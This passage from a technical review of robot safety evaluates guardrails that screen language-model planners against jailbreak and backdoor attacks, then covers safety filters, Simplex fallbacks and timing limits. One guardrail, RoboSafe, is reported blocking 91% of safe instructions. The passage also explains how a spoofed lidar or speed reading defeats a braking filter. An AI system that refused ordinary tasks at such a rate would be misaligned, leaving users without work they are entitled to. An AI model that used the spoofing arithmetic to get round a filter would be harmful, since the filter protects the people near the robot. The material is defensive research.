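| EMBGuard | Planning | 19.62% | 18.21% | 26.76% |
| MADRA | Perception | 13.41% | 24.60% | 5.67% |
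| RoboGuard | Planning | 23.85% | 23.70% | 3.34% |
| AgentSpec | Control | 35.55% | 31.56% | 3.68% |
| RoboSafe | Control | 5.75% | 15.07% | 74.92% |

With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe reduced harm the most but blocked 91.00% of the safe instructions. The robot completed 11.33% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail. AgentSpec blocked 3.36% of the safe instructions and kept the completion rate at 63.76%, but it prevented only about a quarter of the harm.

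RoboSafe's low harm figure is weak evidence that it can recognise danger, because it intervened almost as often in safe episodes (91.00%) as in unsafe ones (92.76%). A guardrail that refused every request would have prevented all the harm. Llama Guard at the perception stage intervened in 60.00% of unsafe episodes and 2.68% of safe ones, which is a much more useful result even though it allowed more harm.

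These results are hard to reconcile with *RoboSafe*'s own report that agents completed 89% of safe tasks. Both tests used GPT-4o agents, the same simulator and tasks from the same collection. The discrepancy could come from how the two teams implemented the guardrail or connected it to the agent. A designer shouldn't rely on either result until somebody reproduces one of them.

RoboGuard's result is also puzzling. Wang and colleagues count an attack as bypassing a guardrail if the guardrail never intervenes. By this measure, 82.05% of attacks bypassed RoboGuard, yet the rate of harmful outcomes fell by half. Even if every intervention had prevented a harmful outcome, intervening in 17.95% of episodes could have lowered that rate only to about 30%, but it fell to 23.85%. Wang and colleagues attribute the reduction to RoboGuard's ability to make the planner try again. They may have counted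 an attack as a bypass if the revised plan passed, or the planner may have behaved differently from one run to the next.

RoboGuard allowed far more harm on this benchmark than in its original tests. The benchmark covers many household hazards, such as pouring water on a laptop, whereas the original tests mostly concerned where a wheeled robot went and whom it approached. Constraints suited to dangers from the robot's movement may miss these household hazards.

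### Why images made the classifiers more lenient

Wang and colleagues also gave the two classifiers the robot's camera image along with the text. Attacks then bypassed the classifiers more often at both stages, even though an image can show a hazard that the request never mentions, such as a candle next to a curtain. At the perception stage, adding images raised the bypass rate from 40.00% to 54.46% for Llama Guard and from 33.07% to 64.07% for EMBGuard. At the planning stage, the rate rose from 44.42% to 66.11% for Llama Guard and from 38.04% to 66.23% for EMBGuard. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek-V3.2.

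Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary kitchen scene dilutes the warning signs in the text. But the images also reduced false alarms. At the planning stage, they lowered the share of safe instructions blocked by Llama Guard from 21.67% to 11.71%, and by EMBGuard from 31.10% to 19.40%.

A classifier that had only become more lenient would show the same pattern. To find out whether images make it worse at recognising danger, researchers would have to adjust its threshold until the false-alarm rates with and without images matched, then compare how many attacks it caught. Urbina and colleagues recommend this comparison for detectors of false sensor readings. The results still show that adding a camera image to an existing classifier, without adjusting anything else, can let more attacks through.

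### Choosing where to put the check

A check at the perception stage can stop an attack soonest. The episodes that Llama Guard stopped took 2–6% as long as they would have without a guardrail when it checked only the request, and 30–88% as long when it waited for a plan. An early check also causes fewer false alarms, perhaps because a detailed plan contains many actions, such as picking up a knife, that look risky out of context. But a check on the request alone cannot detect what a compromised planner does with it, so it offers little protection against a backdoor such as MuTRAP.

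The planning stage is the first point where a guardrail can examine the whole sequence, and the arm hasn't moved yet, so the bleach rule naturally belongs there. However, the guardrail has to predict what the scene will look like at each step, and the prediction may be wrong by the time the arm gets there. For example, somebody may have put a fork in the microwave after the guardrail approved the plan.

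A check at the control stage can use the latest information about the scene, but by then the robot may have carried out part of the plan, and stopping halfway can create a new hazard. For example, if the robot has already poured bleach into a cup when the guardrail stops it from adding coffee, the cup of bleach is still on the table. The robot may need a safe way to finish or undo what it has started.

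The time a guardrail takes depends more on how it reaches a decision than on where it sits. With GPT-4o as the planner, the guardrails' own processing added these amounts to an average safe episode:

| Guardrail | Processing time per episode |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec | about 0 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | 0.12–0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | 22.81 s |

*RoboSafe* reports a much smaller figure, 0.15 seconds to check and carry out an action, compared with 0.13 seconds without the guardrail. The two measurements are not equivalent, because the earlier one covers a whole episode, which contains many actions. But the additional 0.02 seconds is very little time for a large vision-language model to write a new rule, so *RoboSafe*'s figure may include only the time needed to run an existing rule.

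A delay of several seconds may be acceptable before the household arm starts to clear a table, but a check that slow would be useless for the road vehicle, which travels 76 m in 7.59 seconds.

A designer could combine the stages by checking the request with a fast classifier, the plan with an automaton and each action with fixed rules. Each layer would make up for some of the others' weaknesses, but their false alarms would add up. If Llama Guard and AgentSpec made independent mistakes at the rates in the GPT-4o tests, together they would block about 6% of safe requests. Wang and colleagues tested each guardrail separately, so their results don't show how much harm such a combination would prevent.

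### What the simulated test leaves out

Checks at the control stage are easier in the simulator than they would be in a real kitchen. Wang and colleagues note that RoboSafe's conditions used the simulator's own record of the scene, which is correct by definition and includes the fork behind the microwave door. A real arm has to infer what is in the microwave from its cameras, which may have a poor view or be deliberately fooled, so a guardrail that works well with perfect information could miss the fork.

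The attacks were also limited to changing the wording of the user's request, so the test didn't cover backdoors, misleading signs in the room or adversarial patches. RoboPAIR revised its requests against the planner, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat a particular guardrail. An attacker who could try requests repeatedly against the complete system might do better. Ravichandran and colleagues ran that kind of test on RoboGuard, though with a different robot and a smaller set of harmful tasks.

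Both planners are older models, and their limited ability affects the harm figures. Without a guardrail, the GPT-4o agent completed only 64.77% of its safe tasks, so some harmful plans probably failed because the robot couldn't carry them out. A more capable planner might refuse more attacks, but it would also be better at completing those it accepted. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to how a robot with a current model would perform. The order of the guardrails is somewhat more reliable, because Wang and colleagues got the same overall ranking with both planners. That ranking gives equal weight to harm, bypasses, false alarms, task completion and delay, which a hospital and a warehouse would weigh differently.

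The harm MADRA allowed rose from 13.41% to 24.60% when the planner changed from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to attacks that adapt to each planner. However, one of the largest changes involved the BadRobot attack that uses a fictional setting, and they describe that attack as a fixed template. The differences may instead come from the debate's outcome varying from run to run.

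### When there is no plan to read

All these guardrails depend on words or named actions. The household arm's language-model planner supplies them, but Liu and colleagues point out that a robot that passes the user's instruction directly to a VLA may have no readable plan. The bleach rule cannot check a VLA's motor commands because none of them is labelled "pour" or "serve".

A guardrail can still check the instruction and the camera images before the VLA receives them, but it has the weaknesses of any check at the perception stage. The designer could also add a second vision model that labels what the arm is doing, and an automaton could then track those labels as if they were steps in a plan. But the second model could recognise pouring only once the arm had started to pour, and an adversarial patch might fool both it and the VLA.

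Another option is to train the VLA to describe its next step in words before it moves. A guardrail could check the description, but the motion might not match it. A VLA with a backdoor might output "cut the apple" and then move the knife towards somebody's hand.

The household arm has the same problem in the motions that carry out its plan. A guardrail should approve "Pick up the kettle" as a reasonable step, but the VLA determines how fast the kettle moves and whether it passes over someone's head. The arm starts a new chunk of motions about every half second, which leaves no time for a debate between language models. The practical checks at that speed are on the motion's force, speed and distance from people.

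## Limiting motion with safety filters and fallback controllers

Limits on force, speed and distance can protect people even when nobody has checked whether the plan makes sense. Designers enforce these limits mainly with fallback controllers and safety filters. A fallback controller is a simple, well-verified controller that takes over when the main one is no longer trustworthy. A safety filter leaves the main controller in charge but changes each proposed motion only as much as needed to keep it within stated physical limits. Engineers can prove that either method prevents certain collisions, even if an attacker has jailbroken the planner or planted a backdoor in the VLA. But the proofs assume an accurate state estimate, which a sensor attack can falsify.

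### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha described a design called Simplex in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines an unverified main controller, a verified fallback controller, and a switch that chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

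*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. The system runs the fast program and checks that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the system uses the slow one. A protective layer lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change them. The output is then correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could do the sorting instead of the fast program.

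This is a stronger claim than a low failure rate, and it makes Simplex useful for security. The argument holds even if an attacker wrote the main controller, as long as that controller can only propose commands and cannot interfere with the other two parts.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because there is often no single correct command. Under Sha's rule, the switch therefore rejects any command that might take the machine into a state from which the fallback could not keep it safe, and accepts all others. He gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

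For the small road vehicle approaching a parked lorry, the fallback could be full braking. At 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s every second, the vehicle needs 10 m to stop. To stop at least 2 m short of the lorry, it must start braking at least 12 m away.

The switch has to act at about 12.5 m rather than 12 m, because the next command will run for 30 ms before the switch can check again. If the main controller accelerated at 3 m/s² during that time, the vehicle would travel 30 cm and need 18 cm more to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general technique of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on how much the state can change in one time step.

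Switching back to the main controller too soon could leave the machine alternating between controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets a minimum time under the fallback controller so that the robot is stable before the main controller resumes.

Stopping in a straight line is an easy case. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. For more complicated machines, the hard part is working out which states are recoverable. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some designs save computing time by calculating in advance when to switch to the fallback. Others check sequences of commands while the machine runs, and use a stored safe sequence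 if the check takes too long. Adhikary and Dey (2026) write in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods of designing fallbacks set no real-time deadline for correcting the machine's course.

The proof also requires the fallback and the switch to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. An operating system fault that crashes the switch removes the protection, and an attacker with root access could crash the switch deliberately.

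### Deriving a safety filter for braking

In the Simplex example, the vehicle gets no help at 13 m and brakes as hard as it can at 12.5 m. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a formula, h, for the machine's safety margin, which is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle, a suitable formula is

h = d − v²/(2a) − d₀

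where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the strongest braking available and d₀ the gap to leave at the end. The term v²/(2a) is the stopping distance, so h is the road left over after an emergency stop.

The filter lets the margin h shrink no faster than αh, where α is a constant the designer chooses. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 3 m may shrink by at most 3 m/s, and a margin of 10 cm by at most 10 cm/s. The margin can approach zero but can't become negative.

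A few steps turn this rule into a limit on the acceleration u, which is negative when the vehicle brakes:

1. The distance d shrinks at the vehicle's speed, so it changes at a rate of −v.
2. The speed changes at a rate of u, so the stopping distance v²/(2a) changes at a rate of vu/a.
3. The margin h therefore changes at a rate of −v − vu/a.
4. The rule requires −v − vu/a ≥ −αh. For a vehicle moving forward, this gives

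u ≤ a(αh − v)/v

Suppose the vehicle is 15 m from the lorry, with v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s², d₀ = 2 m and α = 1 per second. The margin is h = 15 − 10 − 2 = 3 m, and the acceleration limit is 5 × (3 − 10)/10 = −3.5 m/s², so the vehicle must brake at 3.5 m/s² or more. The filter substitutes braking of 3.5 m/s² if the main controller proposes to hold a constant speed, but leaves a proposal to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged.

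*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version for machines with many motors. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that still satisfies the condition. A standard optimisation routine can usually find this command quickly enough for real-time control.

When h reaches zero, the limit is −a, or full braking. A vehicle that starts with a positive margin will therefore never need to brake harder than it can. The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. A vehicle travelling at a steady 10 m/s starts to brake 22 m from the lorry if α is 1, and 14 m away if α is 5.

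The derivation does not depend on how the main controller behaves. Even if a compromised planner commanded full acceleration at every update, the vehicle would stop about 2 m short, given a small allowance for the 30 ms between updates.

### How a false distance defeats the filter

If an attacker makes the lidar report the lorry at 25 m when it is 15 m away, the filter calculates a margin of 13 m and a limit of 5 × (13 − 10)/10 = +1.5 m/s². The filter then permits the vehicle to speed up when it should require braking.

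If the reading stays 10 m too long and the main controller tries to hold 10 m/s, the filter only starts to brake when the lorry is 12 m away. It brakes too gently because its target stopping point is 8 m beyond the front of the lorry. The vehicle hits the lorry at about 7.3 m/s (26 km/h).

A false speed can be worse. If the distance reading is correct but the speed sensor reads 5 m/s instead of 10, the filter permits acceleration of 5.5 m/s². The filter also needs an accurate braking figure. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a vehicle 15 m from the lorry is already too close.

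The proof therefore covers any mistake the main controller could make, but not an error in the state estimate or the motion model. A residual test or a cross-check might detect a sudden 10 m jump in the reported distance, but an attacker who introduces the error slowly has a better chance of evading both.

### Allowing for errors in the estimate

One fix is to assume the estimate could be wrong by up to a stated amount and choose a command that is safe in the worst case. Dean and colleagues call their version a measurement-robust control barrier function. It subtracts from the safety condition a penalty equal to that maximum error multiplied by the condition's sensitivity to errors. Part of the penalty grows with the size of the command, because a large command can be dangerous when its effect is uncertain.

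The calculation is simple for the vehicle if only the distance is uncertain. If the reading could be wrong by up to ε metres, the filter uses h − ε in place of h:

u ≤ a(α(h − ε) − v)/v

The table applies this to the vehicle at 10 m/s. A negative limit means that the vehicle must brake by at least that much.

| True distance | Reported distance | Error allowed for (ε) | Margin used | Limit on acceleration |
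|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 15 m | 0 m | 3 m | −3.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 25 m | 0 m | 13 m | +1.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 25 m | 10 m | 3 m | −3.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | 25 m | 10 m | 3 m | −3.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 15 m | 10 m | −7 m | −8.5 m/s² |

With an allowance of 10 m, the filter responds correctly to the spoofed reading in the third row. But it brakes just as hard in the fourth row, where the reading is true and the lorry is 25 m away. The vehicle would stop 12 m short of every real obstacle and could never pull up close to the vehicle ahead in a queue at traffic lights.

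The problem is more serious in the last row, where an obstacle first appears at a reported 15 m. The filter requires braking of 8.5 m/s², but the vehicle can brake at only 5 m/s². Dean and colleagues note that designers often relax the condition and heavily penalise violations, so that the calculation always has an answer. The machine then gets a command, but the safety guarantee no longer holds.

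*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a method that accounts for both limited brakes and uncertain state estimates. The method uses the estimated state to predict the path a backup controller would follow, and requires that path to stay safe by a margin that covers the estimation error. If the machine starts in a state that meets this requirement, there is at least one safe command within its limits.

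Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, then tested a version on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. These experiments address imperfect perception, but an attacker could cause errors larger than the bound engineers measured during normal operation.

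A detector can bound the error an attacker can cause without being detected, but the bound may be large. The cumulative-sum test in the earlier speed-sensor example allowed an undetected position error of 9 m after a minute. If the vehicle used that position to calculate its distance from an obstacle on a map, ε would have to reach 9 m. Better detection would let the filter restrict motion less, so the two defences are worth designing together.

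### When no steering command suits every possibility

Steering makes the trade-off between safety and caution harder. Suppose an obstacle is almost directly ahead, but its estimated position could be off by a metre to either side. It is best to steer away from the side the obstacle is on, but the estimate is too imprecise to determine which side that is.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two existing kinds of filter. The first calculates the safety condition at the estimated state and adds a margin, as Dean and colleagues do. The paper finds that these filters tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows. The second looks for a single command that is safe for every possible state, and becomes overly cautious when it is unclear which way to steer.

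The compromise assumes the worst case for how the safety margin would change without steering or braking, but calculates the effect of the command only at the estimated state. This lets the machine commit to one side. That side could be the wrong one, so a second calculation checks whether the command is safe for every possible state. If it is, the guarantee holds at that moment.

Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation. This filter is faster and less cautious, but has no formal guarantee. With it, a Unitree Go2 robot dog got through a field of obstacles despite position errors that made the robot collide when it used a standard filter. In the final stage of training, each simulated run had a random error that stayed constant. An attacker could choose the error's most harmful direction and change it as the robot turned, so it is uncertain how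 well the filter would handle an attack of that kind.

### Limiting the number of false sensors

Another approach sets no limit on the size of the error but assumes that the attacker can corrupt only some of the sensors. Suppose the vehicle's lidar reports the lorry at 15 m and its radar reports 25 m, and at most one of them is under attack. The vehicle can't tell which distance is true, but braking at 3.5 m/s² is safe in both cases. It would brake the same way if the false reading were 500 m.

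*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and Ames, 2024) presents a safety filter for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command. The filter is designed for attacks that leave several plausible states and allow an unlimited estimation error. A follow-up, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), calculates the safe commands without first working out the possible states.

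*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) represents the barrier with neural networks and proves that the resulting commands are safe for every pattern of faults and attacks in its model. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) addresses the less-studied case where an attacker targets both the lidar and the sensors that measure the machine's own motion.

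These guarantees hold only for the patterns of false sensors included in the model. If the designer allows for one false sensor and the attacker corrupts two, the proof no longer applies. An attacker can also stop the vehicle by fooling just one sensor, as with a rule that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle.

### Adding a filter to a VLA

A VLA outputs motions without a list of obstacles, so a filter needs its own way to find out what the arm should avoid. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a filter, called AEGIS. It works as follows:

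1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. A second model finds that object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints convert its outline into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software removes stray points and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper.
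4. A barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids. If the VLA's next motion would close the gap too quickly, the filter substitutes the closest motion that satisfies the barrier condition.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the models identify it correctly and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. They tested AEGIS with the VLA π0.5 on 1,600 simulated attempts at tabletop tasks with obstacles in the way. AEGIS reduced collisions from 82.9% of attempts to 31.1% and raised task completion from 57.8% to 67.5%. The filter itself took 0.356 ms per motion.

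The collision rate was still 31.1% with the filter, despite its proof. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as choosing the wrong object or making the ellipsoid too small. One cleaning step discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the point cloud, which could easily cut off the neck of a bottle. In some other cases, the gripper avoided the obstacle but another part of the arm hit it.

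To avoid collisions, the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the VLA then behaved erratically. On the longest tasks, the completion rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

### Covering the rest of the arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS by covering the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and by tracking the hazard as it moves. Repeating the full detection would be slow, so the software follows small patches of the image between frames and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid to match every five motion steps, or four times a second.

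Agarwal compared this filter with AEGIS on the same simulated episodes, some with fixed hazards and some with moving ones. Here a collision means the hazard moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been.

| Hazard | Filter | Collisions | Tasks completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| Fixed | AEGIS | 30.8% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| Fixed | Five ellipsoids | 27.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% |
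| Moving (average of six tests) | None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| Moving (average of six tests) | AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Moving (average of six tests) | Five ellipsoids | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The AEGIS result with fixed hazards is close to the 31.1% that Hu and colleagues reported, even though Agarwal used a different model to name the hazard. With moving hazards, the reduction in collisions compared with AEGIS was statistically significant, but the increase in tasks completed without a collision was not.

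On a real arm, the filter reduced attempts in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, and completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. The filter took about 2 ms per motion on a laptop's main processor, so the household arm could run it locally even though its VLA runs on a remote computer.

Agarwal's guarantee applies only to a fixed hazard whose position and shape the filter has exactly right. Agarwal treats the results with moving hazards as measurements only. If no motion satisfies all five constraints, the current software carries out the VLA's original motion, whereas a Simplex design would switch to a verified fallback. Without that fallback, an attacker who could make the constraints conflict would turn the filter off just when the arm was close to something.

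The experiments included no attacker, but Agarwal did test the filter with a false hazard position. When Agarwal moved the hazard's ellipsoid 25 mm from its proper place, the filter kept 92.0% of its benefit, and at 50 mm it kept 72.6%. An attack could do more damage than these averages suggest, because the attacker would choose the direction of the error.

For a household, the bigger problem is that both filters choose one hazard at the start of a task and guard against only that one. They don't protect someone who reaches across the table a few seconds later unless that person's hand was the chosen hazard. The moving hazards in the tests also travelled at only 5 cm/s, whereas a hand moving at 1 m/s would travel 25 cm between tracking updates.

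### Constraints written in words

A user might want the arm to avoid the wine bottle today and the milk tomorrow. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter that takes such a constraint in words. They based it on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method of calculating which states are recoverable. It gives each state s a value:

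V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here h(s) is the current safety margin and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it always takes the safest available action. If V(s) is negative, the robot will enter an unsafe state whatever it does. Classical methods can calculate V only for systems with a few variables, so Tabbara and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from camera images, the robot's joint readings and the written constraint.

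The filter allows a proposed action if its estimated value is high enough. If not, it generates alternatives and picks the passing one closest to the original. Tabbara and colleagues tested it in simulation, with 50 scenes per task. When the arm had to move a block past named obstacles, the filter reduced collisions from 76% of attempts to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to about 6%.

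These are poor results for a safety device, although the filter did respond to the words. In scenes with two objects, where the controller steered the arm towards one of them, the arm touched the named obstacle in 26% of attempts and an object it was allowed to touch in 74%. With unfamiliar objects, it touched the named obstacle in 52% of attempts. The filter worked better when the constraint was to pick up coloured blocks in a set order. The unfiltered controller always picked the wrong block, whereas the filtered one followed the order in 80% of attempts with three blocks.

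Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter can't guarantee that the robot will obey the constraint. It accepts a range of instructions but sometimes fails to enforce them, whereas the braking filter handles only one kind of danger but does so with a proof.

### Harms that geometry cannot express

A keep-out region can stop some attacks that begin in the planner. A filter that kept the knife 10 cm away from hands would have stopped the backdoored robot from cutting at a plastic hand, even though the planner called for the cut, as long as the filter located the hand correctly.

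Other harms don't depend on distance. An arm that puts medicine in the rubbish makes the same motion as one that throws away a wrapper, at the same speed and just as far from any person, so no limit on the gripper's path could block one and allow the other. Tabbara and colleagues list several more such harms, including spilling a liquid, making a stack unstable, picking something up from an unsafe side and placing a heavy object on a fragile surface. A keep-out region is also unsuitable when the task requires contact with something dangerous, so Agarwal's filter covers only objects that the arm should leave alone.

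Designers can express some of these harms as geometric constraints if they write the right rule. For example, they could define h as the distance between the medicine and the bin, minus 30 cm, and an ordinary filter would then keep the two at least 30 cm apart. But another component would have to recognise the medicine, track which box it was in, and identify empty packets as safe to throw away. A false label could defeat this rule, as it could the bleach rule.

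Vision-language models may not recognise such harms reliably. Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven of them 250 images in which the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid, and 250 in which it had not. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures and correctly passed 95.2% of the safe images. Two others labelled every image safe. A single image may not show that an object has moved, which made the test harder. Even so, deciding whether a bottle has tipped over should be easier than deciding whether a medicine is still needed.

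Feng and colleagues recommend checking plans and actions against physical constraints while keeping separate requirements for meaning and context. A check on the plan would have to detect that the household arm was about to throw away the medicine, and the motion filter would keep the arm from hitting anyone who reached in to retrieve it.

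## Acting in time: stopping, slowing down or recovering

A defence must detect a problem, choose a response and carry it out before the harm occurs. Li and colleagues warn that a safety check can make the right decision and still fail because computing it took too long.

### How long each machine has

In the braking example, the small road vehicle has 3 m to spare before it must brake fully to stop 2 m short of the lorry. At 10 m/s it covers those 3 m in 0.3 seconds. If a check takes half a second, the vehicle travels 5 m in that time and stops with its bumper touching the lorry, even if the brakes respond instantly. In general, the time available for detection and decision is the safety margin h divided by the speed.

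Three perception updates fit into 0.3 seconds. The cumulative-sum test in the speed-sensor example needed about that long to raise an alarm, so it would use up all the available time before the vehicle chose a response.

The household arm has more time. Suppose its gripper moves at 25 cm/s, can stop within 5 cm and is 20 cm from somebody's hand. It can travel another 15 cm, which takes 0.6 seconds, before it has to start braking. That is enough time for a motion filter but not for a guardrail that takes several seconds, so the guardrail has to finish before the arm starts moving.

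A drone in flight can't stop safely by switching off its motors. From a height of 10 m, it would hit the ground after 1.4 seconds at about 14 m/s. The closest it can come to standing still is hovering, which requires constant motor commands based on an estimate of the drone's tilt. If an attacker is disturbing the gyroscope, that estimate is wrong and hovering may be impossible.

A walking humanoid is even harder to stop. Modelled as a weight balanced 90 cm above its ankles, it tips faster the further it leans. An uncorrected lean of 1 cm grows to 2.7 cm in half a second and to about 14 cm in one second, by which time the robot is probably falling. To stop safely, the humanoid may have to take another step, so its balance controller and the sensors it depends on must keep working until the robot has stopped.

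### When the clock starts

The time available to respond runs from the start of the attack, but a stealthy attack may never raise an alarm. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) therefore calculates a cautious upper bound on how long the system can remain safe under attack, based on the largest error that would not raise an alarm. The designer uses this bound to plan the response.

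The same reasoning applies to the vehicle, which a stealthy attack could push half a metre off centre in just over three seconds. A designer could therefore require a correction from another source, such as lane markings, at least every three seconds, even without an alarm.

*Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) addresses attackers who have taken over the controller. It treats detection time as random because that time varies with the attack. Its method restarts the controller at fixed intervals as well as after an alarm. The fixed interval limits how long an undetected attacker can stay in control. Restarting doesn't help against a laser aimed at the lidar, because the laser will still be there after the restart.

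*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) chooses the control rules and recovery timing together so that the system stays safe between one intrusion and the next. An example in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows why the slowest part matters. Three connected temperature controllers came under attack at the same moment. Two had recovery times of 11.6 ms, but the third needed 140 ms. It failed to recover, and the average temperature fell below its safe limit.

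### The delay from securing messages

Encryption and authentication also take time, so a designer might be tempted to leave them out. Many robots use ROS 2, a software framework whose programs exchange messages through a system called DDS. An optional security extension authenticates the programs and encrypts their messages.

*Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (Kim, Smereka and colleagues, 2018) reports early tests between two computers, with messages of 16 to 12,000 bytes. The security extension almost doubled the delay in some cases, and the extra delay grew with message size. A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the whole connection, added less delay. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) tested each measure alone and then both together, and describes a cumulative effect on delay. Because the added delay depends on the method and message size, a designer has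 to measure it on the actual machine.

A ratio can make a small added delay look large. If a delay doubles from half a millisecond to one millisecond, the road vehicle travels an extra 5 mm. *Comparison of Middlewares in Edge-to-Edge and Edge-to-Cloud Communication for Distributed ROS2 Systems* (2023) reports that security raised the average delay in one set-up from 72.11 ms to 77.35 ms. In *FogROS G* (2022), a system that connects robots securely to remote computers, cryptography and message-relaying software together added an average of 14 ms.

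At 10 m/s, these delays add about 5 cm and 14 cm to the distance travelled, out of the 3 m to spare. A message that passes through several computers may be delayed several times, but even then encryption is unlikely to be the main reason a vehicle brakes too late. An extra 5 ms would be too long for a humanoid's balance loop, which runs every millisecond, so that loop has to stay on one computer or use a much faster internal link.

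Protection adds relatively more overhead to small messages because part of that overhead is the same for every message. In tests with medical monitors, *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) reduced the overhead by encrypting messages in batches. Batching would suit a robot's logs, but a braking command shouldn't wait for a batch to fill.

All these figures are averages, but one late message may be enough to cause a collision. An attacker on the network can delay messages, for instance by repeatedly triggering the exchange that ROS 2 programs use to find one another.

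### Acting on an old image

The household arm's action chunks cause a much longer delay than encryption does. The ten motions in a chunk take just over half a second. Suppose it also takes 0.1 seconds to send an image to the remote VLA, process it and return the motions. The image is then 0.1 seconds old when the chunk starts and more than 0.6 seconds old when the chunk ends. A hand moving at 1 m/s could travel over 60 cm in that time.

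A check that runs only when the VLA produces a new chunk also misses people who arrive partway through the chunk. The arm can instead check for people throughout the chunk, using a camera feed it processes on board. It can also carry out only the first five motions of each chunk before getting a new one. That cuts the maximum age of the image to just under 0.4 seconds, but the VLA has to run twice as often, and the arm may pause between chunks if the VLA can't keep up.

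### How false alarms add up

A faster check gives the machine more time to respond, but checking more often creates more chances for a false alarm. If a vehicle runs a check 10 times a second, and each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, it will have a false alarm about every 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. With three such checks, independent of each other and each able to stop the vehicle, it will have a false alarm about every 56 minutes. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, each driving eight hours a day, would make about 8,600 needless stops a day.

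If the operator will accept one needless stop per vehicle in 240 hours of driving, or about a month of eight-hour days, each of the three checks would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 26 million.

Showing that a check is this reliable takes a long test, because a test with no false alarms doesn't mean that the rate is zero. In *When Weak Reports Matter* (2026), which studies networks of receivers that detect drones, 64 empty scenes produced no false alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as 4.6% per scene, at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, showing that the rate is at most 1 in 26 million would take about 78 million checks without a false alarm, or 90 days of continuous driving.

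The calculation also assumes that each check is independent of the one before. In practice, false alarms are likely to come in bursts, because a wet road or a reflective building affects many checks in a row. Bursts cause fewer separate stops than the calculation predicts, but some stops may last until the vehicle has left the area. For the same reason, a test on dry roads is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate in heavy rain.

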